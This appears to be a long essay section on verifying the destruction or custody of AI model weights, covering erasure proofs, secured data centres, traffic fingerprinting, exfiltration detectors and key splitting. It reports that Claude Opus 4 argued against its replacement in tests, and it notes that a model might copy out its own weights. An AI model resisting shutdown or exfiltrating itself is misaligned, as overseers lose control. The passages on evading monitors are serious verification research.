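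l(v) = h(v, l(v₁), …, l(v_d))

Here l(v) is the content of block v, v₁ to v_d are the blocks leading into it, and h is a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The graph is designed so that a device that had discarded some blocks would have to compute a long chain of hashes to rebuild many of them, and would miss the deadline.

The lighter of the two seed-based protocols needs chains of only about 16 hashes, because it assumes that a device can compute very few during a round. That assumption suits a sensor, but a server's processor can probably compute 16 hashes in a few microseconds. The stronger protocol would take too long on a large machine. By Bursuc and colleagues' formula, filling 2.2 terabytes takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ hashes, or five hours at ten billion hashes per second. Sending 2.2 terabytes of random data over the fast link would take about three minutes.

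The timing must be strict, and the proofs must allow for a helper that adapts. Trujillo-Rasua proposed a timed protocol in 2019 and proved it secure in a simplified model. Bursuc and colleagues found that a cheater could drop the parts of memory that later questions could no longer reach. His model was too abstract to capture this weakness.

Timing is a poor defence in a data centre. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the checker allows 10 microseconds more than an honest answer needs, a helper up to a kilometre away could still reply in time, and the most likely helper is in the next rack. The examiner should disconnect every cable except the checker's and remove any wireless card, which is much easier with a server than with thousands of wireless sensors. The 2024 protocols would then be a backup in case somebody missed a cable.

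### Tests on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comparison of these protocols on real devices. They programmed seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the small chips that run household gadgets. A laptop a metre away acted as the checker, communicating with the chips over Bluetooth. They erased 2 kilobytes on two of the chips and up to 8 kilobytes on the third.

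| Protocol | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, 2010 | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s | All |
| 2024, random data | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s | 90% |
| 2024, seed, stronger | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s | 90% |
| 2024, seed, lighter | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s | 90% |

No protocol was best on all three chips. Those that send enough random data to fill the whole memory did well on the two slower chips, where communication took little time compared with computing. On the third chip, the Bluetooth connection was the bottleneck and the seed-based protocols were faster. Gil-Pons and colleagues recommend sending random data when the network is fast, as it is in a data centre. On one of the slower chips, changing the hash function cut the time the stronger seed-based protocol took to fill the memory from 129 seconds to 26.

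The 2024 protocols used 71 rounds, enough to show that at least 90% of the memory is erased, with a one in a thousand chance of being fooled. This number was chosen as a good compromise for small devices, since proving 99% would take hundreds of rounds. On A's server, the remaining 10% would be 10.2 terabytes, enough for ten copies of the model. An older protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, so nearly all of the data could remain.

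The experiments measured speed and memory use but did not test whether a helper could cheat, and the Bluetooth connection may have been too slow to prevent cheating. On the fastest chip, the 71 rounds took about 6.6 seconds, or 93 milliseconds each. A signal in fibre could travel 9,000 kilometres and back in that time, so a helper that avoided Bluetooth's delays could be on another continent. Bursuc and colleagues point to faster exchanges in other systems, such as contactless payments, but they did not test the speed of their own rounds.

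The largest test erased 8 kilobytes, and A's server has more than ten billion times as much memory. The idea should work at any size, but nobody appears to have published a test on this kind of server.

### The hidden corners of a server

The checker can fill only the memory it knows about. AI servers commonly have eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model, each with its own memory. Eight H100s add 640 gigabytes to the 2 terabytes of working memory, and four of them could hold the compressed model. The checker has to fill these memories in the same session as the rest, and each chip should compute the digest of its own memory.

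There is also a cruder method for accelerators and working memory, which lose their contents within minutes once the power is off. An examiner who watches someone unplug the server can be fairly sure that nothing remains in them and then concentrate on the drives.

Spare flash blocks are harder to deal with. If A's drives have as much spare capacity as the one in the draft guidance, 100 terabytes of usable storage comes with almost 14 terabytes that the checker cannot fill. An ordinary user could not hide a model there, but an engineer who rewrote the controller's software might be able to. Ahn and Lee propose checking whether a block has been wiped by counting how many of its bits differ from the original data. The drive can correct small errors, so a block passes only if there are too many differences to correct. But someone would have to keep a copy of the original data for this test,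 which defeats the purpose of erasing a dangerous model.

The simplest way to cheat is to leave an undeclared drive in the server. A drive the size of a stick of chewing gum can store several terabytes, and A could alter the server's software to hide it. The examiner therefore has to open the case and compare the contents with the manufacturer's parts list. The many tiny memory chips on a circuit board can be ignored. They could hold a few kilobytes of malware, but even the compressed model needs 250 gigabytes.

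For A and B, the best procedure is probably to remove every drive, melt the drives in front of both sides, cut the power for an hour and let A keep the rest of the server. New drives cost very little compared with the $100 million a hidden copy would be worth. If A insisted on keeping its drives, the examiner could run their built-in sanitise command and then fill them with random data. A copy in the spare blocks would then survive only if the command had failed or somebody had tampered with the controller.

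The method is less useful on a cloud host's machines, because filling a disk would destroy other customers' files. The host would first have to move those files elsewhere, and the examiner would have to make sure the weights didn't go with them. At a classified site such as Los Alamos, an examiner without a security clearance would have to test the machine from a distance and trust the laboratory to disconnect everything else.

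### Deletion certificates from quantum physics

Quantum physics offers a way to prove, without examining a machine, that its holder has deleted data, provided the data was in quantum form from the start. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published such a scheme in 2020. The sender encrypts a message and stores it in a row of quantum particles, mixed with particles that carry random check values. The recipient doesn't know which are which, and reading both kinds correctly takes two incompatible measurements.

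To delete the message, the recipient applies the measurement for check values to every particle and sends the results to the sender. This measurement destroys the information in the particles that carried the message, so the recipient can't read it afterwards, even with the key. The sender compares the results with its record of the check values. A recipient who had already read the message would have disturbed the check values, so the results would almost certainly be wrong.

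The scheme works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Model weights are ordinary data, and any number of people may have copied them before the split. If A put its copy into quantum form and then proved the deletion, the proof would cover only that copy. Keeping the weights in quantum form from the start would not work with present technology. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, far more than any quantum memory can store, and today's chips need the weights as ordinary numbers to run the model.

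## Showing that no copy of the weights remains

Suppose A melts its drives in front of B's observer, and the cloud host and the testing partner do the same with theirs. No declared machine now holds the weights, but B still can't be sure that A didn't keep an undeclared copy, and A has the same worry about B.

Searching more machines helps only a little, because nobody can thoroughly search the home of every engineer who worked on the model, and files, unlike nuclear material, have no material balance to check. A and B need evidence that no copy could have left the places they know about, or that somebody would probably have noticed if one had. The quality of that evidence depends mostly on when collection began.

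### Barnett's argument

Barnett makes the strongest case that nobody can provide this evidence today. He gives four reasons why a government that owns a dangerous model may be unable to convince its rivals that every copy is gone, even if it is.

1. The weights are easy to copy.
2. Ordinary training has already scattered copies before the model is finished.
3. The developer is better placed than any thief to take a copy. Even tamper-proof logs might miss it, because someone with access to the hardware may be able to extract weights from it without using the software that writes the log.
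4. A copy may have left before anyone began watching.

Barnett concludes that governments should stop such models from being trained at all. If a developer trains one anyway, he thinks governments should monitor the developer's chip use and keep watching for weights leaving, but he concedes that even this might not be enough.

All four reasons are sound, but the late start is the hardest to answer, because nobody can go back and guard the building earlier. Easy copying and scattered checkpoints are serious problems only if copies can get out of the building, and the developer's advantage depends on who guards it.

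### Keeping the weights in one place

If no copy of the weights has left a data centre, the parties don't need to know how many are inside. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips in one building and saves a thousand checkpoints. No inspector could count the copies reliably, but the parties can wipe or melt everything in the building that stores data, which would also destroy any checkpoint that everyone had forgotten.

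Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that proving people are following rules about a model's use requires a credible way to limit what an inspector must examine. One of their proposals is to keep every copy at a small number of secured sites that either have no outside connection or sit behind a monitored boundary. They warn that if people can copy a model freely, control over its later use may be very limited.

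In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose keeping the weights in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a few others. They think this is the most promising way to know every place where a model is running. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years to prepare. It would need continuous monitoring and security against both outsiders and the people who run the building.

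The most detailed plan for such a building is a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a level of protection meant to withstand the best-equipped intelligence services. The draft assumes attackers who could assign 1,000 experts to one theft and spend up to $1 billion over several years.

The draft puts the developer's work on a network with no outside connection. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where software can read the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only tested and signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that stealing a whole model would take too long to be worthwhile even if every other defence failed.

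The effect of such a limit is easy to calculate for the 1-terabyte model and for the compressed version of 250 gigabytes.

| Outbound limit | Time to move 1 TB | Time to move 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 6 years |

Copying the weights is easy only over a fast connection. A compressed copy can be sent out four times as quickly, so any limit on outgoing data should be based on the compressed size.

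A limit of 1 megabit per second would let out about 31,000 tokens per second, if a token (the chunk of text that a model produces at each step) takes about four bytes. That is plenty for a company's own researchers but too little for a public service. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each would send out 1.6 gigabytes of text every second, so its ordinary traffic would reach a terabyte in about ten minutes.

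Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They designed it mainly for a company close to automating AI research, which would get most of its model's value from internal use. The limit would also suit a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release, since that model has no customers. It would come too late for a model that turned out to be dangerous after a year on the market, because a host like AWS would already have its own copies.

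### Who guards the building

The SL5 draft is less useful against the developer itself, because the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the site. This is reasonable for a company that wants to keep thieves out, but B would be relying on A's word that the site was secure. To guard against disloyal employees, Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve critical operations on the weights, and staff with the highest clearance must enter the most sensitive areas in pairs. But if both people answer to the same manager, their presence or approval is weak evidence that the manager followed the rules.

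An outsider would therefore have to take part from the beginning, with seals on the outbound connection and the right to inspect it. Company B could not ask for this because it does not exist before the split. A government agency or an auditor could take this role if the developer agreed or the law required it.

The draft also allows large transfers out of an enclave on encrypted drives, carried by hand with physical safeguards. The drives would need serial numbers and signatures at each handover. This problem is more familiar, because inspectors know how to keep a chain of custody for physical objects.

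The standard is at version 0.1 and does not describe existing sites. The non-profit task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help. They also doubt that a long-distance link between two sites can withstand attacks by a hostile state. If it can't, developers that train one model across several sites would have to change their methods or give up on it.

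### Tying the weights to particular chips

Another approach is to assume that files will be copied and make the copies useless. The developer encrypts the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, using keys that the manufacturer builds into the hardware. Someone who took a copy couldn't read it without one of those chips. To destroy the model, the parties would collect and melt the chips that hold the keys.

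Encrypting the weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them would let inspectors track chips instead of files. Chips have serial numbers, a factory made a known number of them, and nobody can duplicate one in a few minutes. If only 72 chips could decrypt the model and the inspector saw all 72 go into the furnace, nobody would need to find the remaining copies of the encrypted file.

The chips that do the decryption aren't secure enough yet. Scher and Thiergart doubt that they would withstand a determined state, and Thiergart and colleagues find the same weakness in current products. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attack. An owner who wants a secret copy has the chips in his own building and can take as long as he likes to attack them. Fixing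 this would take years, because manufacturers have to design the missing protections into new chips.

Encryption also has to be in place before training starts, or an early checkpoint may survive in plain form.

Scher and Thiergart mention a more speculative arrangement, in which a monitored centre would do a small part of the computation for every answer, such as one of the model's layers. Nobody could run the model without contacting the centre, so shutting it down would disable every copy. The withheld part would have to be very hard to reproduce, because someone with the other layers might be able to train a replacement for far less than the price of a new model. If so, the model would still exist by the measure of recovery cost.

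Governments could also limit which models AI chips can run. If nearly all chips accepted only approved models, few could run a hidden copy. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to six years and say it would probably fail for any model that runs on consumer hardware. Harack and colleagues describe a related check that records every model a chip has ever loaded. It could reveal that A had used a hidden copy on monitored chips, but it would not cover chips outside the scheme, and a model of this size needs only a few of those.

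### Recording what leaves a data centre

Even if a building has an ordinary fast connection, a record of everything that passed through that connection could still provide evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for making such a record in four steps.

1. Equipment on every cable between the data centre and the outside world computes digests of all the traffic.
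2. The inspector receives the digests and nothing else. The developer keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the inspector picks some digests at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a separate secured facility.
4. The facility checks that the data fits the digest and that the computation the developer declared really produces it. The inspector learns the result without reading the data.

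The developer can't swap in less incriminating data afterwards, because it would have a different digest. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibre, giving each side its own copy of the signal so it can repeat the calculation.

The inspector needs to check only a sample. If a share f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one with probability

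1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks would catch false reporting in 0.1% of the records with 96% confidence. A single leaked model could be a much smaller share. Suppose a busy service sends out 50,000 terabytes in a year, and one terabyte of that is the stolen model. If all records are the same size, the leak makes up 1 in 50,000 of them, and 3,200 checks would find it only about 6% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 150,000 checks. Computers could do that many, and an inspector could look at unusual transfers first, but the developer would have to keep the whole year's traffic until the checks were done.

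This is still a design on paper, and Cankaya and colleagues say that it needs testing. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Most of the parts are ordinary, and banks and armed forces already use similar equipment. The design assumes that data can leave only through the recorded cables, so someone else would have to make sure that no one carried out a drive or installed a hidden transmitter.

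The recordings would create two difficulties when the parties deleted the model. The inspector needs a working copy of the model to re-run the computations, so A and B would have to finish the audit before destroying the last copy. The digests are also useless without the stored traffic, because B's inspector would have nothing to compare them with. If A took over the archive and then went bankrupt, its trustee might stop paying for 50,000 terabytes of storage.

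### Weights that leave through the model's answers

A model that serves customers has to send them answers, and Cankaya and colleagues consider those answers by far the largest leak their device would leave open. Researchers have begun to test ways of detecting weights sent out in those answers.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested a detector on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest model, it cut the rate at which weights could leak unnoticed by a factor of more than 200. They estimate that leaking a 1-terabyte model, which might otherwise take a day, would take more than 200 days.

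That estimate assumes a modest amount of traffic. Cankaya and colleagues applied the same result to 200,000 chips and found that a terabyte could still leave in under three days. They call this a worst case, in which the attacker controls every answer and the chips are never idle. The two estimates use the same detector, and nearly all the difference comes from the volume of text.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a newer detector on four open models. It caught every leak by a poorly informed attacker, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised the alarm on innocent traffic. When they used the 2025 detector as a simple alarm, it went off for nearly all the innocent traffic. But the new detector missed some slow leaks by a better-informed attacker throughout the 250 answers of each trial. They conclude that this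 kind of checking can reduce leakage through this channel but not eliminate it.

Both groups are trying to protect an owner from a thief who has broken into its servers. A and B would have to use the method against the owner, who is the suspect in their case. The inspector would need his own trusted copy of the model and would have to choose which answers to test.

### What people can say

Machines record only what they are set up to record, so inspectors also need evidence from the people who worked on the model. Scher and Thiergart judge that interviews and protection for informants could both be ready within a year. Neither needs new technology. They are also more flexible than devices, because an interviewer can ask a vague question, such as whether anybody took a copy home to finish some work.

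An inspector can start with the logs, which can prove that somebody copied the weights but not that nobody did. The developer can make the logs harder to falsify by sending a digest of each day's log to an outsider, because a log changed later would no longer match its digest. The inspector can also compare the logs with records that other people keep, such as the host's bills for outgoing data, receipts for drives and door entry records. A log that shows no large transfer in a month when the host charged for one needs explaining.

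An interviewer could see each engineer alone and ask them all who could read the weights, where the backups went, and whether anyone noticed an unexplained transfer. Honest people forget things, so small differences between their answers are normal, and answers that match word for word would be more worrying. Engineers also need to be able to speak without their managers in the room. For international cases, Scher and Thiergart propose giving informants reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance.

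The value of such evidence is uncertain. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI, and three of them depend on people: informants, interviews and national intelligence work. They consider these three the easiest to start but are unsure how well they work. The usefulness of informants depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and the usefulness of interviews depends on whether people can lie undetected. The list comes from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and the paper deals with projects that use thousands of chips for months. A hidden copy that runs on a few chips would involve far fewer people.

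A copy is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person has a 10% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 10% with one person, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. An engineer can copy a file alone, but a company needs many people to profit from the copy, so human evidence is better at exposing a copy in use than one in storage. The reward for informants would raise each person's chance of reporting.

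### How far clean checks can go

The parties can combine all of this in a calculation. Suppose the initial chance that an undeclared copy exists is 20%. An inspector then makes several independent checks, such as a traffic audit, interviews and a search of the backup drives. If a copy exists, each check has a 50% chance of finding it. None of the checks raises a false alarm.

In 1,000 such cases, 200 would have a hidden copy and 800 would not. The first check would find the copy in 100 of the 200, the second in 50 more, and the third in another 25. Of the 825 cases where all three checks find nothing, 25 would still have a copy, so the chance of a hidden copy falls from 20% to about 3%.

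Suppose that half of the possible copies had already left when monitoring began, and that no check can reach them. The checks can then detect a copy in only 100 of the 200 cases. After three clean checks, about 12 of those 100 remain, along with the 100 out of reach, so the chance that a copy remains is about 12%. Even with unlimited clean checks, it would be 100 in 900, or 11%.

In general, let h be the starting chance that a copy exists, d the chance that a check finds a copy within its reach, e the share of copies out of reach and n the number of clean checks. The chance that a copy remains is

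h·m / (h·m + 1 − h), where m = e + (1 − e)(1 − d)ⁿ

| Clean checks | All copies within reach | 10% out of reach | 50% out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% | 11% |

These numbers illustrate Barnett's point about the late start. After the third check, spending on further checks achieves almost nothing in the right-hand column. Spending on monitoring that starts before training moves the parties one or two columns to the left.

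The calculation depends on assumptions that A and B may not share. Nobody has measured how often departing engineers take weights with them, and 20% is only an illustration. If B initially put the chance that A was hiding something at 40%, it would still put it at 25% after any number of clean checks in the right-hand column, which an honest A would find insulting.

The checks also may not be independent. If the traffic audit, the interviews and the search of the backups all start from the same access log, all three could miss a copy that isn't in the log. Together they might then be worth only one check, which would leave an 11% chance that a copy remains instead of 3%.

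This calculation works better for forgotten and stolen copies than for deliberate cheating. A thief or a careless engineer leaves a copy wherever it happens to be, but a company that wants to keep the model will look for a place that nobody checks. For that company, the share out of reach could be close to 100% even if it is small for everyone else. The trial in which each company hides marked files could help to estimate d, but not e, because the companies would be hiding their files after the inspector arrived.

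A figure of 3% may be good enough, depending on the harm the model could do. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who told Congress in 1988, while defending the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." But a side that cheated on that treaty with a few missiles would have gained little, whereas a holder who kept a single copy of the weights would still have the whole model.

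### What a split adds

In the invented example, nobody confined the weights from the start. By the time the developer splits, there are copies in its own data centre, with a cloud host and with a testing partner. A and B are close to the position Barnett describes, and the split makes it worse in several ways.

When a company splits or dissolves, staff leave just when inspectors most want to interview them. The SL5 draft would have the most trusted staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave, but a promise to the old company is weak if neither successor clearly inherited the right to enforce it. The separation agreement should give both successors that right. It should also schedule the interviews for when staff are still employed, since few engineers will give up a day to talk to a former employer's auditor.

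Dividing a company's computers also involves a lot of copying. Technicians may duplicate whole storage systems so that each half has what it needs, often against a deadline and with spare drives and temporary servers that nobody records. A terabyte moving to an unfamiliar machine would normally look suspicious, but during the split it looks routine. Some of those drives will hold checkpoints, and the people who made the copies may not know it.

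The accounts also change, because each successor sets up its own login system or a buyer merges the staff into an existing one. An engineer who was "user 412" in the old logs gets a new number, and the old one may go to somebody else. An inspector who later finds that user 412 copied a large file may be unable to identify that person unless somebody saved the list that matches old accounts to new ones. When administrators combine two groups of users, they can also accidentally give people permission to read the weights who never had it before.

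In the calculation, a split raises both the chance that a stray copy exists and the share of possible copies that no check can reach. Suppose that the intact company would have had a 20% chance of having an undeclared copy, with 10% of possible copies out of reach. If unlimited checks found nothing, that chance would fall to 2.4%. If the split raises the two figures to 30% and 50%, the same checks could lower the chance only to about 18%.

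The directors could avoid most of that damage by deciding on deletion before they announce the split. They could bring in an outside inspector, seal the weights where they are and give the inspector copies of the logs and the list of accounts. The technicians could then divide everything else. The inspector would audit the traffic and interview the staff before the last copy went into the furnace. The model would be out of use for some weeks, which matters little if both successors have already agreed to give it up.

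The directors can't seal copies that have already left, so the host and the testing partner would have to search their own machines, with an inspector watching if their contracts allow it. This is the main reason to confine a model before training it, but a developer can hardly keep every model in a guarded building in case one turns out badly. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, suggest a score that could help a developer choose which models to confine. It rises with the computing used in training, the sensitivity of the data and the model's ability to act on its own, and it would sort models into legal tiers. A developer can estimate the first two before training begins, but may not learn how well the model acts on its own until a copy exists.

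## Joint custody instead of destruction

If half of all possible copies of a model had left before monitoring began, there would still be about an 11% chance that one survives after ten checks found nothing. Even if A and B melted every declared drive, they could still suspect each other. They could instead keep one encrypted copy under joint custody, so that neither could open it alone.

Joint custody does not remove a hidden copy, and the sealed copy might leak. The table gives the chance that somebody ends up with a usable copy, assuming the sealed copy has a 1% chance of leaking each year and the parties keep it for five years.

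| Chance that a hidden copy survived the checks | If the parties destroy everything | If they keep a sealed copy for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 11% | 11% | 15% |

Keeping a copy multiplies the danger by about 250 if the developer confined the model from the start, but adds only about four percentage points if deletion is hard to confirm. An inspector who suspects someone of running the deleted model can compare its answers with those of the kept copy. Researchers can study the copy to prepare defences against a stolen one, and the parties can reverse their decision if they overrated the danger. So joint custody makes most sense when the checks came late and the danger is in dispute.

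### Splitting the key

The parties can encrypt the file and divide the key among several holders. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each holder a point on a curve, and any six points are enough to recover the key.

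To split a key D so that any three of five holders can recover it, the parties pick two random numbers, a₁ and a₂, and form

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x²

Holder 1 gets q(1), holder 2 gets q(2), and so on. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work back to q(0), which is D. If the key is 7 and the random numbers are 5 and 3, the five pieces are 15, 29, 49, 75 and 107. Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the key by calculating 3 × 15 − 3 × 29 + 49 = 7. Two holders learn nothing, because for every possible key exactly one curve passes through their two points. (For this to be strictly true, the arithmetic has to use remainders after division by a prime number.)

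The five holders might be A, B, an arbitrator, a government agency and a university laboratory. Shamir thought such schemes suited "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate. The parties choose how many pieces are needed to recover the file. If they require too many, a few lost or withheld pieces can make it unrecoverable.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design key-sharing schemes, split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three parts to decrypt the votes. According to Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could read the results. As heise online's *WTF* points out, the association had evidently feared collusion between two trustees more than locking itself out. It ran the election again and, the journalist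 Graham Turner reports, adopted a rule that any two of the three parts would be enough.

The next table shows the trade-off, assuming that each holder has a 10% chance of losing its piece, a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each piece, and these events are independent.

| Pieces needed | Chance that the holders lock themselves out | Chance that a thief can open the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
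| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |

The association's lockout wasted an election, whereas a lockout for A and B would accidentally destroy the sealed copy, which is close to what they first intended. They should therefore prefer a strict rule, such as requiring four of five pieces. That rule would also let any two holders destroy the model by destroying their pieces.

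### When a holder dissolves

If the university laboratory closes, the four remaining holders can still open the file under a four-of-five rule, but only if they all agree. The bigger worry is who ends up with the laboratory's piece. It is a very short file that could pass to whoever buys the old laptops, or a bankruptcy trustee could claim it for the estate. If A bought the laboratory's assets, A might hold two pieces.

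In the classic scheme, a stolen piece stays valid indefinitely. Shamir suggested drawing a new curve that gives the same key and handing out new pieces. Pieces from different curves can't be combined, so stealing one piece before the change and another after it doesn't help a thief. *TeeDAO* (2026) describes newer schemes that refresh the pieces at regular intervals and can change the set of holders while the key stays the same.

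Refreshing helps only if at least two of the five holders destroy their old pieces, because under the four-of-five rule any four old pieces would still open the file. Shamir notes that a departing executive's piece is gone only when he has made it inaccessible even to himself. The parties must again trust someone to delete something and report it truthfully, but two honest holders are now enough. They should name a replacement for each holder in advance and refresh the pieces as soon as a holder announces that it is closing.

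Opening the file is the riskiest moment. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, a machine briefly assembles the whole key and then destroys it. With threshold cryptography, the holders can decrypt a file jointly without assembling the key anywhere, and according to *Thetacrypt* (2025) NIST is standardising such methods. But the decrypted weights are still exposed, and whoever runs the machine could copy them. Holders can also compute on divided data, so that nobody sees the whole. Each multiplication then takes several rounds of messages, which is probably far too slow for a large model that performs billions of multiplications for every word. For now, the holders would have to open the file in a guarded room with no outside connection and melt the machine afterwards.

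### Reasons to keep the weights

Anthropic has made the fullest case for keeping weights. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

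Anthropic keeps old weights partly for ordinary reasons. Researchers can still learn from old models, particularly by comparing them with new ones. Some users find a certain model especially useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable, and a company that has kept the weights can offer it again. But a preserved model may not be available to users. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after retiring it on 5 January 2026, but declined to promise the same for every model in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

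Another reason to preserve weights is safety, since a model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to resist replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the testers left it no other option, it misbehaved in ways that Anthropic found concerning. The reason Anthropic calls most speculative is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. The company therefore interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but does not commit to acting on them.

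A failed developer's creditors and opponents would care more about evidence. So far, disputes over preserving AI evidence have been about chat logs, but weights could be next, since a plaintiff may want to test whether a model reproduces its articles. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to the news organisations and authors suing it. The court found even unrelated conversations relevant (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). The news organisations later accused OpenAI of deleting logs and asked for sanctions (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denies that it broke a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

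If A and B destroyed a model while such a case was pending, they could face a similar accusation. Joint custody would avoid this, because a court officer could hold one of the pieces until the last lawsuit ended.

### What happens when Anthropic ends

Anthropic promised to keep the weights "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", but did not name anyone who would keep them afterwards. In the constitution it wrote to shape Claude's character, Anthropic adds that it will "try to find a way" to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist. It makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them.

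Neither document mentions a custodian, a fund or a plan for a sale or a split. In a bankruptcy, the trustee would probably treat the weights as property to sell, and a statement of good intentions would give nobody an obvious right to stop the sale. The hope of preserving the weights also creates a danger, because a dissolving developer would be looking for someone to take its models, possibly including dangerous ones, while its security staff were leaving. Anthropic could deal with both problems by choosing outside holders now and dividing a key among them, with instructions for each model.

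### Reasons to destroy them anyway

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines that a released model turns out months later to be extremely dangerous, for instance because it can help design biological weapons. The company would have to be able to shut it down quickly, and he thinks keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, since an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. He finds this situation plausible, so he concludes that Anthropic should not have committed to preserving model weights. The commitment's exception for extreme cases partly answers this objection, though the only example the company gives is a legal duty to delete.

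He also rejects the argument that keeping weights makes models less likely to resist shutdown. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI, it should never have deployed that AI. This is convincing as advice about what to build, but less helpful to a successor that has inherited such a model, although the successor can leave it switched off.

Custodians can also change their minds. A four-of-five rule relies on the holders deciding independently, but a new government might pressure the agency, the arbitrator and the laboratory all at once. A and B might decide they would rather sell the model together than guard it. If four holders cooperated, they would have a usable model, and the fifth could object but not stop them.

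Even custodians acting in good faith face pressure to use a model that still exists. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company soon brought it back. For a dangerous model, the pressure might come from an army whose rival had just deployed something similar. Destroying every copy would prevent the custodians from giving in.

A reader commenting on Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model in an isolated facility for safety research, with a date for permanent deletion. A and B could adopt this by having each holder destroy its piece on the agreed day. Once two holders had done so, the remaining three pieces would not be enough to open the file.

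### Proving that a file still exists

A developer may also need to prove that it has kept a file, for instance when a court has ordered it to or when users have relied on a promise to keep it. It can do this with a proof of retention, which shows at intervals that it still has the file. A simple version uses the same kind of keyed digest as the test for whether a machine has been erased.

1. Before the parties seal the file, an auditor picks 120 random keys, one for each month of the next ten years.
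2. The auditor computes the digest of the whole file under each key and stores the keys and digests, which take up a few kilobytes.
3. Each month the auditor discloses one key. The developer computes the digest under that key and returns it.
4. If the two digests match, the developer had access to the complete file that month.

A developer that has lost the file can't compute the digest, and it can't compute digests in advance because it doesn't know the future keys. Reading a terabyte at 2 gigabytes per second takes a little over 8 minutes, so the monthly test takes little effort, and the digest reveals nothing useful about the weights. But the test doesn't show that the file contains the model, because a developer could register a terabyte of random numbers and pass every test by keeping them intact. So before sealing the file, the auditor has to load the model from it once and compare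 its outputs with those of the model in service.

Proof of retention also can't show that the file has stayed in one place, since a developer that had sold a copy would still pass the check every month. If the file is encrypted, passing doesn't show that anyone still has the key.

Proving that one has a file is much easier than proving that one doesn't. A can prove possession by answering the auditor correctly once, because only someone with access to the file can do so. A wrong answer doesn't show that A lacks the file, since A could give one on purpose. To prove the file's absence, A would have to rule out every place where a copy might be. The erasure test rules out one machine by filling its memory, but it can't be run on every drive in the world.

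### Watching for a hidden copy in use

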